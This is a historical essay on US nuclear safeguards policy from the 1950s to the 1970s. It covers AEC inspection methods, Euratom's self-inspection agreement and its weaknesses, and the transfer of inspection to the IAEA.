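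Operators keep used fuel under several meters of water, which blocks its radiation. Inspectors counted the elements and looked for Cerenkov radiation, a blue glow that appears when electrons move through water faster than light does. When possible, operators also raised an element toward the surface while the inspectors watched the radiation reading there rise.

Both signs showed that an object was intensely radioactive, as used fuel should be, but neither measured the uranium or plutonium inside it. The AEC described the rise in radioactivity as a qualitative indication, and a government with a reactor could have irradiated a steel dummy containing cobalt until it glowed too. Making one would have been laborious, and a reprocessing plant would have detected the substitution when it dissolved the dummy.

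Inspectors usually could not measure the fuel in an operating reactor directly, so they looked for indirect evidence. They read the main power meter and could check it by calculating the heat carried off by the cooling water. For example, if 200 kilograms of water a second pass through a core and warm by 6°C, the core is producing about 5,000 kilowatts. A reactor running steadily at that power for 200 days uses up about 1.25 kilograms of uranium-235, a figure the inspectors could compare with the reported fuel consumption.

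The inspectors also reviewed charts from selected periods and compared the positions of the control rods, which absorb neutrons, with past experience. Sometimes they watched operators exchange fuel elements and noted how the rods had to move in response. If an element contained less uranium-235 than its label indicated, the operators would have to pull the rods further out to keep the reactor running. The inspectors confirmed that the reactor was running by using their own instruments to detect gamma rays around the cooling system and at the ports where neutron beams leave the reactor. In a pool-type reactor, they could look down through the water and count the elements in the core.

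The AEC's staff thought research reactors were fairly easy to check because a small core has little fuel to spare, so removing a significant amount would often stop the reactor. If the reactor was running, most of the fuel was probably in it. But a running reactor could still contain extra uranium that the operators had put in to make plutonium, which the AEC's paper calls "the diversion of neutrons". Extra uranium absorbs neutrons and should change the rod positions, but a legitimate experiment can have the same effect.

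Most of the meters belonged to the operator, who could have falsified their readings. The AEC had worked on tamperproof instruments and found them difficult to make. Even an untampered power meter gave only a rough estimate of plutonium production.

At laboratories and fuel plants, inspectors counted separate pieces, weighed loose material and took samples back to AEC laboratories for analysis. Sometimes they also watched the plant's own staff analyze samples. They used a spectrometer on powders, pellets and plates. With it they could detect enriched uranium in scrap, or plutonium in a container, even when they could not measure the amount.

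Taking samples home was the best check the inspectors had, because the host government had no part in the analysis. A laboratory can measure the uranium concentration in a few grams very accurately, and multiplying it by the weight of the batch gives the total. A sample from a badly mixed batch can be misleading, however. Finished fuel is harder to steal than loose material, but inspectors could not sample it without ruining an expensive element, so they had to wait until a plant reprocessed it. That analysis was complete but could come years after the fuel had left the United States.

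A government with a 1955 research agreement could have shown inspectors its fuel and refused them a sample without clearly breaking the agreement.

Inspectors also checked whether any experiments using American material or equipment served a military purpose. They could notice an experiment that did not fit its stated aim or that nobody would explain, but they could not tell what a government would later do with ordinary measurements of how neutrons behave in uranium, which are useful for designing both reactors and weapons. The AEC considered diversion of material the more serious danger, and its staff paper deals only with that.

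The AEC's description does not include seals or other monitoring between visits. When the IAEA inspected the Yankee plant, it put seals on the reactor so an inspector returning months later could tell whether anyone had opened it. Without seals, American inspectors had to work out what had happened between visits from records and the condition of the fuel. That was reasonable for a reactor with a few kilograms of uranium in a pool, but the staff wrote that large reactors and reprocessing plants might need resident inspectors and unannounced visits.

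### The value of a right seldom used

The AEC thought a right could be worth having even if inspectors did not use it regularly. Its staff wrote that the rights themselves were "an important element in the total effectiveness" of the system, provided that inspectors kept open the possibility of using them.

In 1956 the large power reactors were still years away, and nobody had worked out in detail how to inspect them. The AEC therefore planned to secure broad inspection rights first and develop the techniques later. A customer is more likely to accept broad rights while it is still waiting for its reactor. If the AEC had asked only for what it could use in 1956, it would have had to reopen negotiations each time its methods improved. In 1965 the staff judged that the right of access was broad enough for any inspection system they could reasonably foresee.

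The other reason was deterrence. A government planning a diversion had to consider what inspectors might do next as well as what they had done on their last visit. If they might ask to see any building that held American material, the government needed a convincing story for every such building, and the story had to match records in Washington that it could not see. Refusing a visit would itself be a warning. The staff concluded that how well safeguards prevented diversion was ultimately a political question, and that if detection was likely, prevention was probably almost certain.

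Occasional inspections could be enough to deter diversion. If each inspection independently has a 50 percent chance of uncovering a diversion, the chance that at least one of three will uncover it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Few governments would risk their fuel supply on those odds unless they wanted a weapon very badly.

The weak point is the assumption that inspections are independent. If a false set of books or a well-made dummy fools the first inspector, it may well fool the next two, and the chance of detection stays close to 50 percent however many visits there are. New methods, different inspectors and unexpected requests make the visits more independent, and broad inspection rights allow all three. A routine inspection with three weeks' notice and a familiar itinerary makes little use of those rights.

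A high probability of detection may not be enough to safeguard power reactors. Ozga reports that a study the AEC commissioned from the Vitro company in the mid-1950s estimated that, even with a 90 percent probability of detection, a country could divert enough material from a power reactor to build a weapon within five years. The AEC task force at the time thought that only a highly intrusive system, covering all facilities, areas and national records, could give maximum assurance. The 1956 agreements gave inspectors much of this access for material of American origin. How much this deterred diversion depended on whether foreign governments expected the AEC to use its rights.

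## The case for letting Euratom inspect itself

The State Department doubted that the AEC would ever use its inspection rights enough to matter. In June 1960 the Department's officials were preparing to defend an agreement with the six-nation Euratom community before the Joint Committee. They wrote in the *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* that American safeguards had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was either unable or unwilling to police them properly. The Department had therefore argued from the beginning that Euratom's inspectors should replace American ones in the member countries, and the United States accepted this in 1958.

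The officials made this admission in an internal paper, which makes it more believable, but they also wanted Euratom to succeed and so had a motive to disparage the alternative. The AEC's inspection record at the time was limited but not bad. According to the progress report that Lay sent to the National Security Council in 1958, AEC teams had inspected all six American-built reactors then in use abroad and met no difficulties. The report also called finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system a "formidable problem".

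The Department's argument also raised a problem for its own solution. The United States was going to keep a right to verify that Euratom's system worked, but if it would not take the trouble to inspect a Dutch reactor, it might not check Euratom's inspectors either.

### European unity and West Germany

The Department also argued that European integration was itself an American aim. The six governments had created Euratom and the Common Market together in the Treaties of Rome. Eisenhower (1958), in *Message from President Dwight D. Eisenhower to Congress*, presented Euratom as part of a movement toward a united Europe that was vital to American security. He asked Congress to approve a joint program to build about six power reactors in the member countries by 1963, totaling about a million kilowatts. Euratom was less than six months old and this was its first major project, so a quarrel over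 inspectors that killed the program could have badly damaged the new institution.

Integration was also a way to restrain West Germany. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had promised not to make nuclear weapons on German territory. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, points out that this guarantee had limits. Adenauer had qualified it with a reference to changed circumstances, and the treaty behind it ran only until 1998. If a European body owned the plutonium in German reactors, that would restrain Germany further, and Germany could accept it more easily because the same rules covered its neighbors' civil plants. Skogmar concludes that restraining Germany became Euratom's main function in the long run.

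AEC officials also judged, in a January 1957 paper that Ozga quotes, that a common European program with effective controls would be safer than competing national ones. Euratom's inspectors could also check material that American inspectors could not, because Euratom's safeguards covered civil material from any source, including the British fuel in Italy's power reactor.

### How Euratom controlled nuclear material

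The Euratom Treaty gave the community's executive, the Euratom Commission, direct authority over the companies and laboratories that handled nuclear material. The community owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in the six member countries, and operators had the right to use it. A supply agency had the first option on ores and nuclear fuel produced in those countries and concluded the supply contracts.

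The Commission implemented the treaty's general powers through two regulations, which Ozga dates to 1959 and 1960. Regulation 7 required each operator to declare the basic technical characteristics of its plant. Regulation 8 required operators to keep accounts of their material, report stocks and movements, and show their operating records on demand. The Commission drew up monthly inventories and compared the reports of shippers and receivers. If a Belgian fuel factory reported sending 500 kilograms of uranium to an Italian reactor and the reactor reported receiving 480, the Commission could ask about the difference.

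Euratom's inspectors came from several member countries and had access to places, data and people. If an operator refused to let them in, the Commission could go to the European Court of Justice, whose decisions were binding. The Commission could also warn an operator that broke the rules, cut off its assistance, take over its operations or remove its nuclear material. The AEC had no such graduated penalties and could act only against a whole country.

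The system was less complete than these powers suggest, mainly because of France. Euratom was supposed to check that operators used material for the purpose they had declared, but the treaty let members declare a military purpose and exempted material undergoing special processing for defense from inspection. The Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly and asked to inspect every French plant except those actually making weapons. France argued that the exemption covered the whole production chain for weapons, and in 1961 it insisted on keeping inspectors out of its plutonium plant at Marcoule and its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte.

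American officials had expected better in December 1956, when the Euratom treaty was still being negotiated and they presumed that the community would have access even to French weapons research.

France could not lawfully use American material for weapons, whatever the treaty allowed it to do with its own, but compliance was difficult to check. AEC officials recognized that inspectors who could not enter military plants would not know whether someone had secretly brought other material into them. Washington concluded that Euratom would have to keep American material physically separate from military work. According to Ozga, this separation was not easy to maintain.

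### The bargaining of 1958

Euratom's negotiators wanted American reactors and fuel but would not accept American inspectors. Jean Monnet, the French official who had done most to promote the community, had told an American diplomat in 1956 that it would be "intolerable" for outsiders to control Europe's nuclear work when nobody controlled that of the United States, Canada, Britain or the Soviet Union. The Europeans also feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. They asked for terms like those in the American agreements with Britain and Canada.

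The demand for equality was less absolute than it sounded. The Netherlands had given American inspectors broad access in its 1956 power agreement, so at least one of the six members had already accepted American inspection, and the Euratom agreement left existing agreements in force. The objection was to a new European institution accepting a lower status than Britain's from the start.

The AEC was reluctant to give way, because doing so would mean abandoning the principle that someone outside the receiving country should control American exports. It also feared that Japan and others would ask for the same terms. In a confidential memorandum of July 1958, Australian officials described the AEC as divided but generally opposed to Euratom's position, and the State Department as generally sympathetic to it. American diplomats in Geneva forwarded the memorandum to the State Department.

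The AEC's negotiators became convinced that Euratom would rather end the talks than admit inspectors from the United States or the IAEA. They accepted self-inspection, and Ozga reports that they also gave up the right to restrict transfers of American material among the six countries and to approve any reprocessing of it. Giving up approval over reprocessing was a substantial concession, since the AEC relied on that control to safeguard plutonium.

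*Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*, sent on May 23, 1958, set out the case to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman. Dulles wrote that two months of talks had made it clear that Euratom would break off negotiations if the United States insisted on its own inspection rights. The community's political purpose required "a status of equality", he said, so it could not accept outside inspection, at least until the major powers accepted it too. He thought that making Euratom responsible for inspection would encourage it to build an effective system, and that American help and the right to check the results gave the United States the assurance it needed.

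Dulles did not tell Strauss that American inspection was worth little anyway. Strauss headed the agency doing the inspecting, so saying this would have been tactless. It would also have weakened Dulles's claim that the United States would make sure Euratom's system worked.

Once the dispute was over, J. Robert Schaetzel, the State Department official who drafted the letter, blamed an "internal squabble" over safeguards for much of the delay in getting the program to Congress (*Letter From J. Robert Schaetzel*). The Joint Committee then showed no interest in safeguards. Its members did not ask about the French weapons program either, and in private they seemed to agree that in France's position they would be building weapons too. Congress approved the program on August 20, 1958.

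### The agreements of 1958 and 1960

The United States and Euratom signed their *Agreement for Cooperation* in Brussels on November 8, 1958. It ran for 25 years and offered the community up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for the joint program. That was about a hundred times as much as the United States had distributed to the whole world by the middle of 1959, and it was the main inducement to cooperate. The program would also have made plutonium. At the rate of the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, a million kilowatts of reactor capacity would produce more than 500 kilograms a year, enough for about 90 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

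In Article XI, Euratom gave the usual guaranty against military use. In Article XII, it took responsibility for a safeguards system that would give "maximum assurance" that the guaranty was being kept. An annex listed the principles the system had to follow. The two sides described these principles as compatible with the IAEA's statute, the Euratom Treaty and the AEC's own comprehensive agreements.

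On paper, the annex gave Euratom's inspectors slightly more power than the AEC had over the Dutch. The Euratom Commission had to approve plant designs, not just review them. Its inspectors had access "at all times" and could question anyone whose job involved the material. The annex also committed them to making any necessary independent measurements. But all these powers belonged to Euratom. Operators sent their reports to Euratom rather than to Washington, and idle material went into Euratom's stores.

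The United States received a more general right to satisfy itself that the system was working. The AEC would help set up the system and advise on running it. The two sides would consult frequently, exchange visits and keep their accounting standards comparable. In letters exchanged in June 1958, they added that each could verify the other's system by "mutually approved scientific methods".

This right was weak because the agreement did not entitle American inspectors to enter a European plant, and Euratom could refuse to approve a method it disliked. The United States could end the cooperative program if Euratom's system proved unsatisfactory, but it was unlikely to do so over a missing report or a canceled visit, because ending the program would have hurt European utilities, American reactor manufacturers and the policy of European integration.

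The Additional Agreement of June 11, 1960, the subject of the State Department's briefing paper, extended the arrangement to limited amounts of material for projects outside the joint program, mostly in Italy. AEC staff had negotiated a much larger deal with Euratom, but the AEC's commissioners reduced it so that Congress could approve it that session. The joint program was shrinking by then. European energy shortages had eased since the Suez crisis of 1956, and the first invitation to utilities had drawn only one firm proposal, for the Italian reactor known as SENN. Utilities eventually built three reactors under the program.

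### Sterling Cole's objection

Sterling Cole, the first director general of the IAEA, fought the arrangement from Vienna. Cole, an American, had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when Congress passed the 1954 Act, so he knew the law and the people involved. He wrote to Strauss on May 12, 1958, and to Eisenhower three days later.

Cole mainly objected that letting Euratom inspect itself went against the idea on which the United States had founded the IAEA, that one international body would eventually control all fissile material. Euratom's six member countries were among those most likely to have large reactors soon, and if the IAEA could not inspect them, it would be left with the world's research reactors. Cole also told Strauss that the United States was unfairly sorting nations into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. He warned that other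 regions would demand the same privilege, leading to a "Latinatom".

The Australian officials also worried that exempting Euratom would confirm the fear of India and other poorer countries that IAEA safeguards would fall only on the "have-not" nations, and would let the Soviet Union call American support for the Agency insincere. Robert McKinney, a former American representative to the IAEA, also believed that backing Euratom undermined the Agency.

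The AEC and the State Department did not deny that other countries might complain, but in the report that Lay circulated they argued that Euratom was a special case because its members were NATO allies and the United States had long supported European unity. Dulles replied that the six countries could not let the IAEA into a crucial part of their economies when its teams might include Soviet and East European inspectors. Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, told the Americans that IAEA inspection would mean inviting neighbors whom nobody trusted into the heart of Europe.

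A more practical reply was that the IAEA could not have done the work immediately. Its rules did not cover large reactors until 1964. That was a reason not to demand IAEA inspection at once, but it did not justify leaving the IAEA out for 25 years. The joint program's first reactors were not due until the end of 1963, and the negotiators could have provided for the IAEA to take over inspection when it was ready. Cole could reasonably have expected at least that.

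Instead he got smaller concessions. The IAEA received the first option to buy any surplus plutonium from the program, which was of little use to an agency with a budget of about $7 million. Euratom agreed to consult the IAEA about making their two systems reasonably compatible, and to consult the United States about a possible IAEA role once the IAEA had safeguards. Ozga reports that Euratom never began the consultations that would have let the IAEA take over.

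Euratom's 1959 agreement with Canada contained similar promises. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Erlewine (1962) forwarded the record of a Brussels meeting at which a Euratom official conceded that nobody had carried them out effectively. The Americans had called the meeting to discuss a plan to make other countries accept IAEA safeguards as a condition of supply. They assured Euratom that the plan would exempt Euratom, its members and certain other countries, such as Britain. By then Cole's categories of trust were close to official policy.

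Cole's prediction about imitators was partly right. Japan did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1976, after it had secured assurances of treatment as favorable as Euratom's. But no other region obtained the right to replace outside inspectors with its own. When Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, they accepted IAEA inspectors alongside it. His concern about the IAEA was better founded, because for most of the 1960s the Agency had no general role in the region where civil nuclear power was growing fastest outside the United States and Britain.

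### Whether the United States checked Euratom

The best evidence in Euratom's favor came from its rival, the IAEA, which had every reason to find fault. In March 1967 the IAEA's Department of Safeguards concluded in its *Study on the Comparison between IAEA and Euratom Safeguards* that Euratom had tighter and more complex control over its material, and that the two bodies used comparable and compatible methods. The verdict is understandable because Euratom owned the material, made rules instead of negotiating them, dealt directly with operators and did not exempt small quantities used for peaceful purposes.

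But the IAEA's staff were comparing the systems set out in the Euratom Treaty and the IAEA's statute, which does not show whether inspectors enforced the rules. According to Ozga, some operators sent late or incomplete reports in the early years, and others sent none. The State Department was probably too generous when it described the reporting system as "full and satisfactory" in June 1960.

In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tons of natural uranium concentrate and never delivered it. The uranium was not American, but it was in Euratom's books. Most accounts hold that the cargo went to Israel. Euratom discovered the loss by comparing shipments with receipts, because the Italian company that was to process the uranium had no delivery to record, but it did so far too late to recover the material. The loss became public only in 1977.

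The United States could have settled some of these doubts by using its right to verify, but it had trouble doing so from the beginning. By March 1959 Euratom was trying to confine American evaluations to its headquarters. Ozga found that the AEC could examine Euratom's techniques but not its records or inspection reports. Euratom also refused to let Americans visit plants to compare the material there with the amount in the books, because it regarded such visits as an infringement of its sovereignty. In 1967 the AEC concluded that it could not evaluate how effective Euratom's safeguards were.

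The United States then largely stopped trying to check Euratom's safeguards. GAO examined the matter for Congress in the mid-1970s, and the unclassified digest of its *U.S. International Nuclear Safeguards Rights* reports that a joint technical working group set up to verify Euratom's safeguards on American material had not met since 1970. At the time, the United States was not verifying that Euratom applied its safeguards effectively, and Euratom did not provide enough information for US officials to judge whether it did. Officials of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had inherited this part of the AEC's work, replied that they had some information and were seeking more.

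GAO did not find that any American material was missing, and it warned that the weaknesses it had seen might be isolated cases. Its finding concerns the American side of the bargain. In 1958 Dulles had argued that Strauss could safely give up inspection because the United States would have the right to check, but about twelve years later the United States was no longer using that right. The State Department had been right in 1960 that Washington would not police foreign reactors, and Washington did not keep checking Euratom's inspectors either.

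### The IAEA comes to check Euratom

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 reopened the argument that Cole had lost, because it would require IAEA safeguards in every Euratom member except France. These countries wanted to keep their own inspectors, and the treaty allowed them to reach a joint agreement with the IAEA. Dulles's condition that the major powers accept inspection too was also closer to being met, since President Johnson had offered in December 1967 to open American civil plants to the IAEA and Britain had made a similar offer.

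According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, seven countries signed the agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in Brussels on April 5, 1973: Belgium, West Germany, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Denmark and Ireland had joined the community that January. France and Britain, as nuclear-weapon states, did not join the agreement and later made their own with the IAEA.

The agreement did not come into force until February 1977, so when GAO reported, neither the United States nor the IAEA was verifying Euratom's inspections across the community. Under the agreement, Euratom continued to inspect, and the IAEA verified Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. The IAEA thus obtained the right to enter plants and compare the material with the books, which Euratom had denied the AEC.

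Howlett (1990), in *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice*, describes a continuing argument between the two inspectorates under this arrangement over which had primary responsibility in Western Europe. They divided the work by type of plant. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* explains that at some plants IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's inspectors at work, and at others the two worked as a joint team. In the early 1990s Euratom and the IAEA adopted a "New Partnership Approach" to reduce the cost of sending two sets of inspectors to the same plants.

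## The case for handing inspection to the IAEA

In April 1965 Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American safeguards were interim and that their logical end was transfer to the IAEA. As early as 1956, before the IAEA existed, the AEC was putting a clause in its agreements that provided for consultation on such a transfer. The clause committed the two governments only to talk, and the first transfer came seven years later.

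Sterling Cole, who had lost the argument over Euratom and since left the IAEA, remembered the plan the same way. He told Congress in August 1962 that he had always understood bilateral safeguards to be a stopgap until an international authority was ready. His testimony is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), the record of a hearing on a State Department advisory committee's report.

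### Reasons for a single inspectorate

Cole worried most about competition between sellers. Uranium was abundant and its producers were looking for customers everywhere. If each supplier set its own rules, he said, one of them would eventually assure a buyer that its safeguards "won't bother you any", and the others would have to follow or lose sales. If every supplier required IAEA inspection, a buyer would gain nothing by shopping around. The AEC's staff agreed in 1965 that competition among suppliers over safeguards would seriously threaten the system.

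The argument depends on all the large suppliers taking part, and in 1965 they did not. Britain was transferring some of its safeguards to the IAEA, but the United States had only held discussions with other Western suppliers. Euratom was a larger gap. When a member of the Joint Committee asked whether anyone had encouraged Euratom to accept IAEA inspection, Charles Thomas, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, could mention only conversations about keeping the two systems compatible.

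Another argument was that outsiders would trust IAEA inspectors more than the supplier's, particularly when the supplier and the buyer were close allies. American officials gave this reason to GAO, and Fasick relayed it to the Senate in 1976. If American inspectors reported that all was well at a reactor in Turkey, a NATO ally, the Soviet Union had little reason to believe them. The IAEA's inspectorate, by contrast, had 14 staff members from 11 countries in July 1965, including two from the Soviet Union and one from Hungary.

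A Soviet inspector would not necessarily have gone to Turkey, though. Governments could object to particular inspectors, and the IAEA consulted them informally beforehand so that they would not need to object. The AEC's staff thought a country should be able to refuse inspectors who might harass it, but not to insist on nationals of its closest friends. A country's rivals had less reason to trust the IAEA's findings the more say that country had in choosing its inspectors.

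Seaborg also thought multilateral inspection would be more objective. Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the subcommittee on the agreements, argued that inspecting had put the United States "somewhat in the role of a policeman" and that the IAEA could do the job with less injury to national pride.

A single inspectorate could also add up all the nuclear material a country had. *The Safeguards* (1959), a memorandum Cole submitted as the IAEA's director general, contained draft rules under which the agency would have considered material under other states' safeguards when deciding how strictly to inspect. If a country had 4 kilograms of plutonium from an American reactor and 4 from a British one, neither supplier would see as much as the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb, but the IAEA would see all 8. With one inspectorate, the country also could not show the same container of plutonium to two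 sets of inspectors who did not share their records.

Officials who spoke to GAO argued that one organization could do the work more cheaply than many suppliers with duplicate systems, and that some suppliers could not have managed it at all. The United States would also save money, because it paid the full cost of its own inspections under the bilateral agreements but only about 32 percent of the IAEA's regular budget, which would cover the inspections the agency took over. The saving would shrink as other suppliers joined, because the United States would also pay 32 percent of the cost of inspecting British and Canadian exports. Cost probably did not decide the matter, since the IAEA's regular budget for all purposes was only $8 million in 1965.

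Seaborg hoped that IAEA inspection would eventually lead to a broader system of arms limitation. Governments that had grown used to foreign inspectors in their power plants might more readily accept them under a disarmament treaty. But the two kinds of inspection are only partly alike, because a disarmament inspector has to look for hidden plants, and Fasick told the Senate that the IAEA had no authority to seek out undeclared ones. Leland Haworth, an AEC commissioner, had warned in 1962 against confusing the two.

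Haworth had a better argument for acting early. He said that nuclear power was bound to spread, and that if an international system was not in place from the beginning, nobody could establish one later. He was largely right. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 could require IAEA safeguards because the IAEA already had rules, inspectors and several years of practice.

Cole's argument about enforcement was weaker. If American inspectors caught a country cheating, he said, the United States could do little except stop its help and publish what it had found, whereas the IAEA had a legal route to the United Nations Security Council. But the bilateral agreements let the United States demand its exports back, and Cole conceded that it could probably take a complaint to the United Nations itself. The IAEA's route was also slow, because its 23-member Board of Governors had to give the offender a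 reasonable time to comply before penalties could follow. Fasick pointed out that the country might finish its weapon in the meantime.

### Writing the IAEA's rules

None of this could happen until the IAEA had safeguards of its own. By May 1959, according to Cole's memorandum, some suppliers had said they might want the IAEA to take over their bilateral safeguards but could not decide until they knew what it would do. The draft rules covered only the IAEA's expected needs for the next three years. They waived safeguards against diversion when a country held less than 100 grams of fissile material, and left large power reactors and reprocessing plants for later.

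The AEC's staff recalled that talks with other members had convinced the United States that the IAEA would never approve a complete system at once. The United States therefore asked for one part at a time. In January 1961, after what Thomas called vigorous political conflicts, the Board adopted the first part, for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, though many members voted against it. At the efficiency of the Yankee plant, 100 megawatts of heat makes about 30 megawatts of electricity, so these rules covered research reactors and only the smallest power stations.

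In February 1964 the Board extended the rules to larger reactors with no votes against. A working group of governments then spent several months rewriting the whole document, and the Board approved the new version in February 1965, again without opposition. The revision cleared up ambiguities more than it changed the system. The IAEA's director general now had to consult a country before assigning inspectors to it, and the text clarified what resident inspectors and access "at all times" meant. Members also accepted inspection without notice. The most contentious point in 1961 and 1964 had been how often inspectors could visit.

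Opposition had faded quickly. Henry Smyth, the physicist who represented the United States at the IAEA, thought this was because Board members had become familiar with the subject and had seen the Americans accept inspection themselves. The United States had put four of its own small reactors under IAEA safeguards in 1962, and added the Yankee plant in August 1964. By April 1965 the IAEA had inspected Yankee three times, twice without warning, as William Webster of the Yankee company had suggested. On the latest visit, a lone Argentine inspector arrived unannounced one morning.

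By April 1965 no other country had followed the example by volunteering a reactor. Britain offered its Bradwell station that June, but the Soviet Union declined to offer anything.

### The 1962 advisory committee

Harlan Cleveland, the assistant secretary of state for international organizations, appointed the advisory committee in the fall of 1961 and made Smyth its chairman. Its report of May 1962 recommended transferring the work done under bilateral agreements to the IAEA "wherever practical". Smyth told the Joint Committee that those two words were a very important part of the recommendation.

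One reason for bilateral safeguards was American military secrecy. Representative Craig Hosmer asked what would happen when the United States took back used fuel that the IAEA had been tracking. The inspectors would want to follow it into American reprocessing plants, which also handled military material. Smyth agreed that this was a real difficulty but thought it would pass once there were purely civilian plants that the United States could open to inspection.

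The committee also had to consider the buyers. The founders of the IAEA had expected it to act as a broker, supplying countries with uranium that automatically came under safeguards, but few countries got their uranium this way. Foreign officials had told Cole that they preferred to deal with the United States because it was quick and generous, although being beholden to one government was awkward for them at home.

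Cleveland responded by proposing to separate inspection from supply. He told the Joint Committee that the IAEA could inspect without being a bank, and perhaps without handling fuel at all, by becoming a third party to existing US agreements. Haworth also thought it more important for IAEA safeguards to be applied generally than for the IAEA to supply material. This was a sensible retreat because it let buyers keep the supplier they preferred. The United States had already sent the IAEA its ideas for such an arrangement with Japan.

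Cole endorsed most of the report but thought it too mild, because it treated safeguards as just one of the IAEA's functions and he thought they were the most important one. He also warned against exceptions for friendly countries, much as he had over Euratom.

### How a trilateral agreement worked

The result was the trilateral agreement. The United States and its partner jointly asked the IAEA to apply safeguards to the material and equipment covered by their bilateral agreement. The three parties then negotiated a text, which the IAEA's Board of Governors had to approve. From then on, the IAEA carried out inspections under its own rules, while the AEC continued to supply the fuel.

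The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first trilateral agreement on September 23, 1963. By April 1965 the United States and the IAEA had such agreements with 12 countries: Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, South Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, Taiwan and South Africa. That was about a third of the countries with which the United States had bilateral agreements. Another five (Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo) had accepted IAEA safeguards because they had received American supplies through the IAEA.

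The IAEA had by then visited some 20 facilities in 11 countries, and American officials knew of no problems with access. Nearly all the reactors were small. Smyth said the real test would come over the next four or five years, when large power plants began to operate.

A transfer suspended the American inspection rights but did not cancel them. Israel's amendment of April 1965, for example, allowed the AEC's rights to be suspended "during the time and to the extent that" IAEA safeguards applied. Israel still needed American approval to have its fuel reprocessed in another country, and its promise of peaceful use to the United States remained in force. Myron Kratzer, the AEC's director of international affairs, explained that under these arrangements a partner also made that promise to the IAEA, so a violation would break two obligations.

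Hosmer asked who would decide that the IAEA was doing the job badly. Thomas replied that the Board could tell the United States that the IAEA was unable to apply safeguards. Otherwise the United States, as a powerful member of the Board, would notice and either have the problem corrected or end the trilateral agreement on six months' notice. Six months is a long time if the country has unused highly enriched uranium, which could be ready for a bomb in less than two weeks. It is also less certain that Washington could have revived its rights in practice.

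### Short renewals as pressure

The consultation clause did not oblige a partner to accept IAEA safeguards, so the AEC used the renewal of its agreements to press for them. With the Joint Committee's strong encouragement, it offered only a short extension as each agreement came up for renewal, until the partner agreed to transfer safeguards to the IAEA. In 1964 Israel got nine months and Brazil one year. When Israel accepted IAEA safeguards, it got ten years. Asked about the difference, Seaborg said that with the shorter periods "we were trying to convince the country involved". The Joint Committee also refused to support a power reactor in India until India accepted IAEA inspection.

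The United States gave Turkey the plainest warning. Turkey asked for a one-year extension in 1965 so that its parliament could consider the transfer. The United States agreed, required a decision by January 31, 1966, and said in a formal note that it would not extend the agreement past June 9 without a transfer. If the agreement had lapsed, Turkey would have had to return its American nuclear material, leaving its research reactor near Istanbul without fuel.

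The method was meant to strengthen inspection, but it required frequent renewals, and governments missed some of the deadlines. Brazil's agreement was due to expire on August 2, 1965, before the Brazilian Congress could approve the new one, so the two governments had to exchange notes confirming that the old safeguards still applied. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, complained about relying on "emergency, patchwork notes and letters". The AEC's general counsel maintained that safeguards continued after an agreement expired and said that other countries had always agreed, but inspection still depended for a time on legal interpretation and goodwill.

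### What the United States gave up

GAO reopened the question in the mid-1970s, when the United States had transferred almost all its bilateral inspection to the IAEA. The obvious case for bilateral inspection, Fasick told the Senate, was that a supplier has more confidence in checks it controls. However, those checks cover only the material it supplied. In a country with several suppliers, an American inspector could account for every American fuel element and still miss a weapons program using material from elsewhere.

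Officials at the IAEA and in Washington also told GAO that a supplier could sometimes negotiate stronger terms than the IAEA, especially if it was the only source and could override the buyer's objections. The Dutch power agreement of 1956, for example, provided for access to all relevant places and data. But Fasick added that suppliers would hesitate to ask for strict terms as more countries began exporting similar goods. Cole had made the same argument in 1962, and it had more force by 1976, so the suppliers' advantage was already shrinking.

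The loss of information was more serious. The IAEA's rules let it share the details of inspections only with its Board and with staff who needed them, because members feared that inspectors would pass on commercial secrets. In 1965 Representative Melvin Price asked whether the United States, as Israel's partner, would receive complete reports on inspections there. Thomas answered, "That is not the intention." The IAEA would report a violation to the Board in detail, so the United States would hear about a diversion that inspectors had found, but it would have little means of judging how thorough the inspections were.

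Eleven years later a State Department official told GAO that a supplier could get few details about the status of its own material. As a partial remedy, Fasick suggested that Congress discuss with the administration having the IAEA publish, for each country, how much material it safeguarded and how much it could not account for. This would have given every supplier, not just the United States, figures to check without disclosing commercial secrets.

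GAO did not say whether American or IAEA inspections worked better, and its evidence could not have settled the question. The American inspectors had worked mostly in the early years and mostly at research reactors, on American types of equipment. The IAEA also dealt with foreign designs, and it was still improving its methods. There was also no public evidence that IAEA safeguards had ever prevented or detected a diversion. American officials nonetheless preferred the IAEA for political reasons.

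## Objections from the countries inspected

Some governments supplied by the United States resisted IAEA inspection for political reasons, though a few of them had accepted American inspectors with much less trouble. Their objections survive mainly in the accounts of American officials, who had their own political reasons for preferring IAEA inspection and were trying to overcome the resistance, so the original objections were probably sharper.

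### Sovereignty and discrimination

India objected from the beginning. Senator John Pastore had presented the plan for the IAEA to a United Nations committee in 1955. In September 1963, as chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he recalled at one of its hearings that the Indians thought themselves "as worthy as anybody else" and did not see why they should accept inspection while other countries escaped it.

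The countries objected partly on grounds of sovereignty. Inspectors enter a country's plants, read its records and take their own measurements, which are powers that governments normally reserve for their own officials. Smyth, who had helped to negotiate with India, described a "general concern about accepting inspectors from another country". American inspectors were also foreign, so this objection alone gave India no reason to prefer them.

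The Americans replied partly by example. Smyth told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1965 that the United States had opened four of its own reactors to the IAEA, partly to show its belief that inspection was "not an intrusion on national sovereignty". The example was limited, because the United States chose which reactors to offer and kept its weapons plants closed.
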